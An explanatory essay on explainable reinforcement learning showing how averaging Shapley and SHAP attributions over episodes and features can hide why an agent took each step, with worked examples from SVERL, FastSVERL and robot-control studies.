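# How whole-episode explanations of reinforcement learning agents can hide the reasons for each step

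## What it means to explain a step, an episode or a policy

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated road, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. Many agents are neural networks whose workings nobody can read directly, so researchers in explainable reinforcement learning try to explain what agents do and why. Because an agent may take thousands of actions in a row, these explanations are usually condensed into an average, a few chosen moments, a diagram or a paragraph of prose. A reader can learn the agent's general habits from such a summary and still not know why it took any particular action.

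### The basic terms

A small invented example introduces the terms. A delivery robot stands at a junction with a parcel that it must take to a door. The door is two moves away by a short corridor and four by a long one. Sometimes a shutter blocks the short corridor halfway along, and a robot that tries it then wastes one move going in and one coming back. A lamp at the junction is red when the shutter is down and green when it is up. The robot loses 1 point for every move and gains 10 for reaching the door.

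The *state* is what the robot observes at a given moment: its position, its battery level and the colour of the lamp. Each of these is a *feature*. An *action* is a move into one corridor or the other, and the *policy* is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An *episode* is one complete delivery, and a *step* is one decision within it. The *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in an episode.

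The *return* is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, the return from the open short corridor is −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. With γ = 0.9, the 9 points from the second move count as 8.1, so the return is 7.1.

A *Q-value* is the return the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and follows its policy from then on. Without discounting, the short corridor has a Q-value of 8 and the long one 6 when the lamp is green. When the lamp is red, the short corridor drops to 4, because the robot makes six moves, and the long one stays at 6. A policy that always picks the higher Q-value therefore takes the short corridor when the lamp is green and the long one when it is red.

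Explaining an agent's choice of action differs from explaining, say, why a program labelled a photograph "cat". Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explainability in reinforcement learning* that an action can affect not only the immediate reward but also the next situation and every later reward. An agent may therefore take a step because of its effect several steps later.

### Three questions about one action

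Suppose the lamp is red and the robot takes the long corridor. Someone who asks why may want to know which inputs drove the action, in this case the lamp and not the battery. They may want to know why the robot did not do something else. The short corridor was worth 4 points and the long one 6, but the robot would have taken the short one if the lamp had been green. Or they may want to know what was expected to happen next, which was three ordinary moves and arrival on the fourth. A complete stepwise rationale would cover all three questions, but most methods cover only one.

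Explanations based on inputs usually use *feature attribution*, which assigns each feature a number for its contribution to an output such as the chosen action. When the state is an image, researchers often draw the attribution as a *saliency map*, a heat map laid over the image. One common way to make this map is to blur one small patch of the image at a time and measure how much the policy's output changes. Explanations based on alternatives can present a *counterfactual state*, a state close to the real one in which the agent would have acted differently. Explanations based on consequences can show the states or rewards that are likely to follow.

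None of these answers can replace another. Baier, Keane and colleagues note in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that attribution applied to a policy network may reveal which features influenced an action without showing how the action serves the agent's long-term objective. For example, someone who knows only that the robot reacted to the lamp does not know that a shutter exists.

### The Shapley value

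The Shapley value is an attribution method with an exact meaning, which matters because people so often average its results. Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953 to divide a joint payoff fairly among players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 seats in which two parties hold 49 each and a third holds 2. Passing a vote takes a simple majority, so any two parties can do it together but none can do it alone. If the parties join a coalition one at a time in random order, the second to join always gives the coalition its majority and gets all the credit for that ordering. Each party comes second in a third of the orderings, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the party with 2 seats has as much voting power as the others.

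For player *i* in a set of players *F*, where *v*(*C*) is the payoff that a coalition *C* achieves, the formula is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr)$$

The term in brackets is the amount *i* adds when it joins *C*. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of *C* come before *i*.

To explain an agent, the features are treated as the players, and the payoff can be the probability of the chosen action when only some features are known. Suppose the robot's lamp is green in half of all episodes and is green now. The probability of the short corridor is 0.5 when neither feature is known and 1 when the lamp is known. Knowing the battery reading changes neither probability. The lamp therefore gets +0.5 and the battery gets 0, which add up to the shift from 0.5 to 1.

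The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, so researchers mostly use approximations, the best known of which are called SHAP. They also have to decide what it means for a feature to be "unknown". Some average over the values that are likely given the known features, while others average over the values the feature takes in general. The two choices can produce different attributions for the same decision.

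Shapley values are the only attributions that satisfy four fairness conditions. The contributions must add up to the total change, players (here, features) who always contribute equally must get equal credit, and a player who never changes anything must get none. The fourth condition, linearity, implies that averaging a feature's Shapley values over many steps gives its exact Shapley value for the average of those steps' games. An average that looks odd can therefore be correct, but it describes an average step that may not occur in the episode.

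Beechey and colleagues warn that, even for a single step, the numbers do not show causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning, although readers tend to interpret them causally.

### Local, global and what lies between

A *local explanation* concerns one decision in one state, while a *global explanation* concerns the agent's behaviour in general. Researchers also distinguish agents that are interpretable by design, such as small decision trees, from agents that are given *post-hoc* explanations, which a separate method produces after training (see the short review in *TREX*, 2026).

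An episode fits neither the local nor the global category very well. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts the literature up to 2024 by what each method sets out to explain, and gives the episode a place of its own:

| Level | What the method explains | Works found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | The agent's behaviour as a whole | 176 |
| Sequence | One particular run of states and actions | 13 |
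| Action | One choice in one state | 90 |

Saulières suspects that the gap between explaining a step and explaining a policy comes from research on classifiers, where there is either one decision to explain or the whole model.

The labels do not show how much single-step detail a method keeps. When researchers compute SHAP values for every state of an episode and plot them together, the survey classifies the result as a policy-level method, even though each value was computed to explain one action. A decision tree that serves as the policy is also a policy-level explanation, and a reader can recover the rule behind any step from it. Only 55 of the survey's 238 papers squarely within the field included a user study, so there is reason for caution about what readers gain from these explanations.

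### Why people condense, and how

The case for condensing explanations is strong, first because agents make so many decisions. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran each trained agent through 2,000 simulations of motorway driving. Each simulation had up to 80 steps, so an agent could make as many as 160,000 decisions. Their local explanation of a decision has 15 bars, one for each combination of five actions and three kinds of reward. A complete set would therefore have up to 2.4 million bars per agent, more than anyone would look at. Baier and colleagues observe that even a simple list of actions becomes hard to communicate when a plan has hundreds or thousands of steps.

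Besides being longer than a single step, a strategy is a pattern across steps, so a person can study one lane change closely without finding out that the driver prefers the right-hand lane. Septon and colleagues note more generally that a local explanation gives no information about how the agent behaves in other contexts. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) describes how people who watch example sequences form a mental model of how an agent will act. Users have also preferred explanations of a policy to explanations of a single action, a finding that comes up again with Temporal Policy Decomposition. Someone deciding whether to deploy an agent probably needs to understand its strategy before its individual steps.

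The methods in the coming cases condense in five ways, and what goes missing depends on which one is at work.

*Averaging* replaces the attributions of many steps with their mean. The order of the steps disappears, and positive and negative values can cancel.

*Selecting* keeps a few steps whole and drops the rest. The explanation then depends on the rule for choosing steps. If a step matters for a reason the rule doesn't consider, the explanation will omit it without any sign that it is missing.

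*Grouping* merges similar states, or the same relation at different moments, into a single box or arrow in a diagram, so the diagram no longer shows how they differ.

*Summing over time* means adding up the rewards the agent expects at successive steps, as a Q-value does. The robot's 6 points for the long corridor are the sum of −1, −1, −1 and +9, in that order. Getting +9 first and then −1 three times would also total 6, so the total doesn't show when the agent expects each reward.

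*Retelling in words* turns the record of an episode into prose. The writer, now often a large language model, decides what to mention and can give a plausible reason that no one has checked against the policy.

### Three agents with the same averages

Averaging is the easiest of these to examine with numbers. This example uses three driving agents and one feature, the gap to the car in front. A positive attribution means the gap pushed the agent towards braking, and a negative one means it pushed the agent away from braking.

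| Agent | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Signed mean | Mean absolute value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Y | +0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | +1.2 | −1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The signed mean makes the gap look irrelevant to all three agents. Averaging absolute values instead shows that the gap matters, but still makes the agents look identical, even though an engineer would want to treat them quite differently. The gap's influence on X changes direction at every step, which might mean a jerky ride. Its influence on Y changes direction once, as one might expect when a car closes in and then pulls away. Z doesn't respond to the gap for half the episode, then responds twice as strongly as X or Y.

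The standard deviation is about 0.85 for Z and 0.6 for both X and Y, so it distinguishes Z from the other two. Selecting the step with the largest attribution would also distinguish Z, but all four steps tie in X and in Y. Neither method can tell X from Y, because the two agents have the same four numbers in a different order, and only a summary that keeps some record of that order can separate them.

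### When the explanation of a step is itself wrong

The example assumes the twelve attributions are correct. In practice they may be wrong, and an explanation can then cover every step and still give the wrong reasons.

The relevant property is *faithfulness*, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), by Jacovi and Goldberg, defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The paper separates this from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can have one without the other. In the paper's example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of how the model arrived at it, which may be worse than receiving no explanation.

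Saliency maps gave an early warning in reinforcement learning that people can read more into an explanation than it shows. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a well-known interpretation is that trained agents learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim for it. Saliency maps do light up around the tunnel. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this interpretation in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* by altering the game. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel. They mirrored the bricks, and then the bricks, ball and paddle together, and the highlight did not carry over. They also reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps, only three of which came with further experimental evidence. The maps may well have accurately measured how the network's output responds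 to changed pixels, but the claim that the agent was "aiming" came from the people reading them, and the tests did not support it.

Language models can easily write fluent explanations, but in at least one careful test those explanations were much less faithful than fluent. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) trained three agents with different preferences in Crafter, an open-world game, and had language models explain the agents' decisions one at a time. An evaluator model turned each explanation into five predictions of the form "change the state like this and the agent will do that", which the researchers checked by running the real policy on the changed states. Explanations from a plain language model scored 0.99 for fluency, but 14% of their predictions came true. Giving the model standard explanation tools raised that to 18%. Splitting each draft into separate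 claims and testing the doubtful ones against the policy before writing the final version gave the largest gain, to 46%. These percentages depend on the protocol and are not shares of true sentences. Still, even for single decisions, the best method got fewer than half of its predictions right.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls measuring faithfulness an open validation problem, since researchers rely on indirect tests that can give conflicting results. For agents, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common test, which removes the features or states that the explanation marks as critical and measures how far the agent's performance falls. This works well for finding what the return depends on, but is less reliable for finding what an action depended on. If the robot's two corridors were equally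 long and always open, and the policy still followed the lamp, hiding the lamp could change the robot's route every time without lowering its score.

There is also a theoretical limit on what many local explanations can establish together. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if, among the functions a user considers possible, it narrows down the predictions on other inputs more than the prediction alone does. They prove that for decision trees of unlimited depth, no finite number of SHAP values is informative, because a sufficiently complex function can match every given explanation in tiny regions around the explained points and do anything elsewhere. They say this calls into question the common practice of averaging SHAP values. The proof covers tabular data, and its definition requires ruling out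 predictions with certainty, where a user might settle for high probability. They did not study agents, though a policy that maps a list of numbers to an action has the same form. They add that local explanations can still serve as heuristics for debugging and exploration, and become informative once the user knows that the function is simple, for instance a tree of limited depth.

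## SVERL: feature contributions that average to exactly zero

The simplest way to summarise an agent's Shapley values is to average them over all the states it visits. Beechey and colleagues studied this average as part of SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), their framework for attributing an agent's behaviour and performance to the features it observes. They proved that every feature's average contribution to the probability of an action is exactly zero, so a feature that determines every decision gets the same average as one that has no effect.

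### Behaviour, predictions and outcomes

SVERL covers three kinds of explanation. A *behaviour* explanation divides the probability of an action among the features. A *prediction* explanation does the same for an estimate of the return, made by the agent or by someone watching it. An *outcome* explanation explains the agent's actual expected return, and credits a feature only if seeing it changes what the agent does in a way that affects that return.

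A game of tic-tac-toe shows the difference between explaining an agent's outcomes and explaining its predictions of them. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game is a draw and the return is always zero. In one position the agent must block the opponent or lose. The outcome explanation gives the opponent's two marks the most credit, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. The prediction explanation gives all nine squares zero, because the predicted result is a draw regardless of which squares are known. Several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's estimates of its return, and Beechey and colleagues warn against treating the results as explanations of behaviour.

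To compute any of these, one has to decide what the agent would do if some features were hidden. Retraining it on fewer features might produce an agent that behaves quite differently, and a placeholder value for "hidden" means nothing to a network that never met it in training. Beechey and colleagues instead take all the visited states that match the visible features, and average the policy's action probabilities over them:

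$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C = s_C\right]$$

Here *s* is the state to explain, *a* is the action, *C* is the set of visible features and *s*<sub>*C*</sub> is their values in *s*. The random state *S* follows the policy's *steady-state distribution*, which weights each state by the share of decisions the agent makes there. The formula gives the policy's actual probability of the action when every feature is visible, and the action's average probability over all visited states when none is. That average is the baseline. No other estimate based on the visible features has a lower mean squared error.

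Prediction explanations use the same formula with the estimated return in place of the action probability. For outcome explanations, the agent uses the averaged action probabilities whenever it is in state *s* and follows its normal policy everywhere else. The payoff is the resulting expected return from *s*.

### Two road signs

In the main worked example, a self-driving car passes two junctions. The sign at the first points right and shows that the destination is 10 miles away. The sign at the second points left and shows 2 miles. The car follows the arrows, loses 1 point per move and gains 10 on arrival, so its return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. It makes half its decisions at each junction.

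Someone who can see neither the arrow nor the distance would predict a return of 8.5. At the first junction, seeing either feature is enough to identify the junction, which lowers the prediction to 8. The feature revealed first gets the whole change of −0.5, and the other gets nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature −0.25. At the second junction, the prediction rises from 8.5 to 9, so each feature gets +0.25. Each feature's contributions therefore average to zero over the two junctions.

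The same happens with the probability of turning right. From a baseline of 0.5, it rises to 1 at the first junction, which gives each feature a contribution of +0.25, and falls to 0 at the second, which gives each −0.25. Each feature's average contribution is again zero, even though the car obeys every sign.

### Why the average is always zero

Proposition 45 generalises this. For any policy π, feature *i* and action *a*, with states *s* drawn from the steady-state distribution *p*<sup>π</sup>,

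$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^{\pi}}\left[\phi_i(\tilde{\pi}_s^a)\right] = 0$$

Corollary 46 makes the same statement about contributions to the predicted return.

The proof depends on the law of total expectation. Under this law, averaging within groups and then averaging the results, weighted by group size, gives the overall average. For example, suppose a car turns right at 60% of junctions in the rain and 20% in dry weather. If half of its junctions are in the rain, it turns right at 40% of all junctions. The proof has four steps.

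1. A Shapley value is a weighted sum of gains, each of which is the change in payoff when feature *i* joins a set *C* of visible features. The weights depend only on the number of features, so they are the same in every state. The average Shapley value is therefore the same weighted sum of the average gains.
2. For a fixed set *C*, the payoff in each state is the action's average probability within a group, namely the states that share the same visible values. Averaging the payoff over all visited states combines the group averages in proportion to group size, which gives the overall average probability.
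3. Making feature *i* visible as well splits the groups into smaller ones. The overall average stays the same.
4. The average gain is therefore the overall average minus itself, or zero, for every set *C*. The weighted sum of these zeros is zero.

In symbols, with *w*<sub>*C*</sub> for the Shapley weights,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi_i\right] = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} w_C \left(\mathbb{E}[\tilde{\pi}_S^a(C \cup \{i\})] - \mathbb{E}[\tilde{\pi}_S^a(C)]\right) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} w_C \left(\mathbb{E}[\pi(S,a)] - \mathbb{E}[\pi(S,a)]\right) = 0$$

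Putting the predicted return in place of π(*S*, *a*) proves the corollary.

The paper's main text credits the result to the efficiency axiom, which requires contributions to add up to the total change. That axiom alone implies only that the contributions' *sum over features* averages zero, because in each state they add up to the action's probability minus its average. An attribution scheme that added 0.1 to the arrow's share and took 0.1 from the distance's share at every junction would still satisfy the axiom, but the arrow would then average +0.1. The total-expectation argument in the appendix proves that each feature's contribution averages zero separately.

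The average is also zero under the other convention, which gives hidden features their values from randomly chosen states, if those states come from the same distribution as the states in the average. Each payoff then combines the visible features of one state with the hidden features of another. Swapping the two states doesn't change the average payoff, so a set of features has the same average payoff as the set of all the others. The average gain when a feature joins a set therefore has equal weight and opposite sign to its average gain when it joins the set of remaining features, and the two cancel.

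Individual values can be informative even though they average to zero. In a dice game that Beechey and colleagues analyse, the agent can re-roll either die, both or neither, and it earns a point if the total is at least 10 when the game stops. The best policy keeps fives and sixes and re-rolls everything else. With a 3 and a 6 on the table, the 3 contributes −0.22 to the predicted return and the 6 contributes +0.23. Across the whole game, a die has a negative contribution exactly when the policy re-rolls it. A reader could therefore work out the agent's entire strategy from the signs of the separate values, but not from the two averages, which are both zero.

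### Averages that do not vanish

The theorem covers signed contributions to one fixed action, or to the predicted return, averaged over the steady-state distribution. Changing any of these conditions can make the average nonzero. The table shows the arrow's contributions in the road-sign example, which are the same as those of the distance.

| Contribution to | First junction | Second junction | Average |
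| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of turning right | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Predicted return | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Probability of the turn the car takes | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome (expected return) | 0 | +2.5 | +1.25 |

The theorem usually does not apply to a single episode. The car is a special case because every trip passes the same two junctions, so one trip covers the whole distribution. The delivery robot is more typical. If we count only its decision at the junction, the lamp contributes +0.5 to the probability of taking the short corridor when it is green and −0.5 when it is red. These contributions cancel over many deliveries, but each delivery includes only one of them. An average over only green-lamp deliveries would also be +0.5. Beechey and colleagues suggest that weighting states differently, for instance by focusing on especially important ones, may give useful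 summaries, but they leave this to future work.

The third row of the table follows the action the car actually takes, which changes from right to left. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) similarly averages each feature's contributions to the probability a classifier gives each example's true label. Summed over the features, these averages equal the accuracy the features add beyond guessing without them. Likewise, the car's two averages add up to 0.5, the difference between certainty about its turn and even odds. These averages show that the signs matter, but no longer show which way the car turns in response.

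Averaging absolute values also prevents cancellation. *φ-Table* (2025) reports that global SHAP summaries commonly do this, which would give 0.25 for the arrow. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends checking whether a feature's Shapley values vary across inputs. The variance of the arrow's contribution to turning right is 0.0625, which at least distinguishes the arrow from a feature that never contributes.

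Outcome explanations avoid a zero average for a different reason. Their baseline is the return from the same state when the agent can't see the features, rather than an average over all states. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes, so hiding the sign doesn't change the expected return. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map. Guessing there would lower the expected return from 9 to 4, and the two features share the difference of 5 equally. Each feature's average contribution over the two junctions is therefore 1.25. Beechey and colleagues say it remains unclear whether this average is useful. A driver couldn't learn from it that the sign matters only at the second junction.

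The group's earlier paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), described the mean of a feature's local contributions to a classifier's predictions as its "global" Shapley value, the same kind of average that the later theorem shows to be zero. For agents, it instead proposed hiding features in every state at once and measuring the effect on the return. In a small grid world, this gave 1.43 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.64 for the vertical one. *BXRL* (2026) proposes extending the approach to any numerical measure of a policy's behaviour. The values from both methods aren't automatically zero, but they describe the policy as a whole and don't give the reason for any one step.

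### One game of Mastermind

Beechey and colleagues also follow an agent through a complete episode of Mastermind, a code-breaking game. The secret code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent has three guesses. After each guess it receives a *position clue*, the number of correct letters in the right place, and a *misplaced clue*, the number of correct letters in the wrong place. Every wrong guess loses the agent 1 point. The features are the cells of the game board, including the empty ones. In this episode the code is AB.

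| Step | Latest clues | Guess | Behaviour | Outcome | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | AA | Empty first row, strongly positive | No feature | Empty first row, strongly negative |
| 2 | 1 in position, 0 misplaced | BA | Position clue, strongly positive | Position clue, strongly positive | Position clue, strongly negative |
| 3 | 0 in position, 2 misplaced | AB | Second guess and its clues, high | Second guess and its clues, high | Second guess and its clues, high |

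At the first step, the empty row shows that the game has just begun. This makes the agent more likely to play its usual opening, AA, so the behaviour contributions are positive. It also lowers the predicted return, because the agent still has to find the code. The outcome contributions are zero because every opening guess is equally good, so an agent that couldn't see the board would do just as well.

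The position clue of 1 then rules out AA and BB, which leaves AB and BA. The clue helps the agent choose a sensible guess and improves its return, so its behaviour and outcome contributions are both positive. Its prediction contribution is negative because a clue of 1 means a slightly lower expected return than a clue of 0 would. With two codes left, the agent can expect to lose another half point on average, whereas a clue of 0 would have left only BB and the agent would have lost nothing more.

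By the third step, only AB is left. The second guess and its clues identify the right action, secure the best possible return, and show that the agent is about to win, so all three explanations agree.

An average over these three steps would combine contributions to three different guesses. It would also hide a change of reason even where no contributions cancel out. The first row contributes positively to the agent's behaviour at both of the first two steps, at the first because it is empty and at the second because of the clue in it. The average would correctly show that the row matters, but not that it matters for two different reasons.

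### Reading the values of a single state

Beechey and colleagues looked for an average because presenting the Shapley values of many separate states and actions "imposes a high cognitive load" on readers and makes the values harder to understand. The theorem rules out averaging, the most obvious way to reduce that load.

Beechey and colleagues warn against inferring an agent's internal reasoning from the contributions in even one state. Their example is a Minesweeper board of 16 squares with two hidden mines. In one position, the unopened squares that contain mines have negative outcome contributions. One possible explanation is that seeing an unopened square makes the agent more likely to open it, which is bad if it hides a mine. To test this, they calculated how much each square contributed to the probability that the agent would open it. These contributions were positive, which supports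 the explanation, but the researchers stress that the outcome contributions didn't guarantee it.

They also correct a mistake in their 2023 paper, where they explained why a taxi's two coordinates contributed different amounts by reasoning about a few combinations of visible features. They had accidentally swapped the two coordinates' values, but the explanation seemed to make sense anyway. A Shapley value averages over every combination, so a plausible explanation based on a few of them can be wrong about the overall value. Other readers will probably make the same mistake, since the people who developed the method did.

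### FastSVERL: cheaper explanations for each state

Exact SVERL values take a lot of computation, because the calculation may have to average over every state for each subset of the features, and 36 features have about 69 billion subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, NeurIPS 2025) introduced a faster method called FastSVERL.

FastSVERL replaces the exact calculation with two neural networks. The first takes a state with some features masked and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. Several states may look the same once masked, so training with squared error moves the prediction towards the average of their action probabilities, which is the quantity SVERL needs. The second network learns to output the Shapley values, using the first network's predictions for many different subsets of features. A final correction makes the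 contributions add up to the right total. After training, one pass through the second network is enough to explain any state. Outcome explanations need another network to estimate the return when the agent acts on partial information.

To measure accuracy, Beechey and Şimşek used a version of Mastermind with two guesses, 8 features and 53 states, small enough to calculate every value exactly. Over 20 runs, the mean squared errors of the networks needed for outcome explanations all fell below 0.01. That threshold would still allow typical errors of almost 0.1, and whether such errors matter depends on the size of the contributions. Errors also carried over from one network to the next, and a network trained on approximate values was less accurate than one trained on exact values.

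Other tests measured how the amount of training needed changes with the size of the problem. In a grid world of adjustable size, it grew roughly as a power of the number of states, while adding features made little difference if the number of states stayed the same. The largest test was a Mastermind game with 36 features and at least 280 billion states. For behaviour explanations, the first network settled after about 1.2 million training updates and the second after about 0.7 million, similar to the numbers for games with 24 and 30 features. These results show that training is stable and practical at this scale, but not that the explanations are right, since nobody can calculate the exact values to compare them with. Beechey and Şimşek point out that even a perfect training score for the second network would only mean that it had learned to explain the first network's approximations.

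They also tried leaving out the first network. The second network then learns from the policy's action probability in one randomly chosen state that matches the visible features, instead of from the first network's average. Each training example is noisier, but the noise averages out. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training with exact answers. The networks can also learn alongside the agent, so that the explanations keep up as its policy changes. With one or two explanation updates per agent update, the error rose sharply while the agent was improving fastest, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low.

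Reducing the computation does not reduce the cognitive load. In the largest Mastermind game the agent chooses among 81 possible guesses, so a full behaviour explanation of one state contains 36 × 81 = 2,916 numbers. Beechey and Şimşek show only the 36 that concern the agent's next guess, as colours on the game board. Most of the credit goes to the second, third and fourth guesses. Beechey and Şimşek caution against over-interpretation, but say these three guesses are enough to show that the code consists of one B and three Cs. They call the first guess, which has almost no credit, "now-redundant".

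The clues on the board don't support that last point. The second, third and fourth guesses leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. The first guess, AACA, had one letter in the right place and none misplaced, so the third letter is C. Only that clue rules out CCBC, and the agent guesses CCCB. The low credit may be an approximation error. It may also be a correct SVERL value, because the agent used the first clue to choose its later guesses, so those guesses could already reveal that clue. The colours alone don't show which explanation is right. Beechey and Şimşek ran no user study, and they call for one to find out when such explanations help people and when the approximations become unreliable.

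## Simulated robots: what average feature importance leaves out

Unlike the signed averages in SVERL, averages of absolute SHAP values don't cancel to zero. They give each input a single score for how strongly it influences the agent's actions. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues tested these scores on a simulated lunar lander and five simulated robots by hiding one input at a time. In most environments, the agents tended to do worse without a high-scoring input than without a low-scoring one. But some robots fell over when they lost a low-scoring input.

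### How KernelSHAP explains a torque

The five robots try to move forward as fast as they can. At every step, the policy reads the positions, angles and speeds of the robot's parts and sets a torque for each motor. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, has 17 inputs and 6 motors. SVERL explains the probability of an action, but a torque is a number on a continuous scale, so Engelhardt and colleagues explained the torque itself, with a separate set of attributions for each motor. For example, if a HalfCheetah motor's average torque is 0.1 and its torque at some step is 0.7, the attributions of the 17 inputs add up to 0.6.

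To calculate them, they used KernelSHAP, an approximation that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced. It explains a state in four steps:

1. Choose many random subsets of the inputs to treat as known.
2. For each subset, keep the known inputs at their actual values and replace the others with values from the *background data*, a collection of states from other episodes.
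3. Run the policy on these mixed states and record the torques.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the torque from which inputs were known. Each input's coefficient is its SHAP value.

With *M* inputs, a subset of *k* known inputs has this weight in the fit:

$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

Very small and very large subsets get the most weight because they come closest to isolating the effect of one input. With 17 inputs, a subset with one known input gets about 6,400 times the weight of a subset with eight. Lundberg and Lee proved that these weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values.

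KernelSHAP normally treats inputs as independent, so it may combine a leg's angle at one moment with its speed at another. Some attributions may therefore depend on how the policy responds to postures the robot never takes.

Engelhardt and colleagues checked how much background data the method needs. They collected about 10,000 states for each robot and reduced them to between 1 and 1,000 points, either by random sampling or by grouping similar states and keeping the centre of each group. Even with five points, the typical difference from the 1,000-point results was well below the normal spread of the SHAP values. Grouping gave smaller errors than sampling and took seconds, while computing the SHAP values could take hours. Because the reference values also came from KernelSHAP, the test measures how consistent the results are but doesn't show whether they are correct.

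### From 102,000 attributions to 17 scores

A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps. With 17 inputs and 6 motors, each step has 102 attributions and the episode has 102,000. Engelhardt and colleagues reduced these to one score per input in two stages. They first averaged the absolute SHAP values of input *j* for motor *a* over *N* states:

$$\text{FI}_{j,a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\phi_{j,a}^{(n)}\right|$$

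This is the usual definition of SHAP importance. Next, they divided the result for each motor by the standard deviation σ of that motor's torque, so that motors with a wide range would not dominate, and averaged over all *A* motors:

$$\text{FI}_j = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{i=1}^{A}\frac{\text{FI}_{j,a_i}}{\sigma(a_i)}$$

Each operation discards something different.

| Operation | Information lost |
| --- | --- |
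| Taking absolute values | Whether the input raised or lowered the torque |
| Averaging over states | When the input mattered, and whether its influence was steady or came in bursts |
| Dividing by the standard deviation | The size of the effect in units of torque |
| Averaging over motors | Which motor the input affected |

Suppose a robot has two motors whose torques both have a standard deviation of 1. One input has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.6 for the left motor and 0 for the right, and another has 0.3 for each. Both inputs average 0.3 across the motors, but an engineer looking for a fault in the right motor could ignore the first.

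Combining actions can also hide differences between them in practice. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extracted logical rules from the policies of two simulated warehouse robots and measured how well the rules matched what the robots did. During training, the match for all actions combined rose from about 8% to almost 30%. The match for loading a shelf rose a great deal, while the match for moving and turning hardly changed.

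*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) charts mean absolute SHAP values for three agents that play the video game Ms. Pac-Man. One agent's values were all close to zero because it took the same action throughout, so there was no departure from its average action to explain.

### Hiding one input at a time

To test their scores, Engelhardt and colleagues calculated them from 1,000 states drawn at random from ten episodes. Then they fixed each input in turn at its average value, ran the agent for 100 episodes and recorded the average return. If the scores predict how much the agent's return depends on each input, higher scores should go with lower returns, giving a correlation close to −1.

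| Environment | Inputs | Action dimensions | Correlation | Variation in returns accounted for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | −0.909 | 83% |
| LunarLander | 8 | 2 | −0.829 | 69% |
| Walker2d | 17 | 6 | −0.687 | 47% |
| Ant | 27 | 8 | −0.557 | 31% |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | −0.530 | 28% |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | −0.036 | 0.1% |

The scores worked well for the lander and for Swimmer, a jointed chain that wriggles through a fluid, although each correlation is based on only eight inputs. In the more complex environments, hiding a lower-scoring input often did more damage than hiding a higher-scoring one.

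Engelhardt and colleagues watched recordings of the agents that did badly when a low-scoring input was hidden. In every episode, either the robot fell, as when the ant landed on its back, or the simulation stopped early because a measurement left its permitted range. Despite their low scores, the hidden inputs were apparently crucial for keeping the robot safe.

Hopper, a one-legged robot, did about equally badly whichever of its 11 inputs was removed, so the scores had little difference in return to predict. Engelhardt and colleagues then trained new Hopper agents, each without one of the inputs from the start, and these did much better. For eight of the 11 inputs, the new agent earned a return of roughly 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the original agent, which had all 11. Most of the inputs were therefore essential to the original policy but not to the task.

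The returns in this experiment are also averages, and one of them combines two very different outcomes. When the policy didn't receive the angle of Swimmer's front tip, Swimmer either swam very well or came to a standstill. The policy still received the tip's turning speed, but that speed is zero at both ends of a stroke, so the agent had to guess which side the tip was on.

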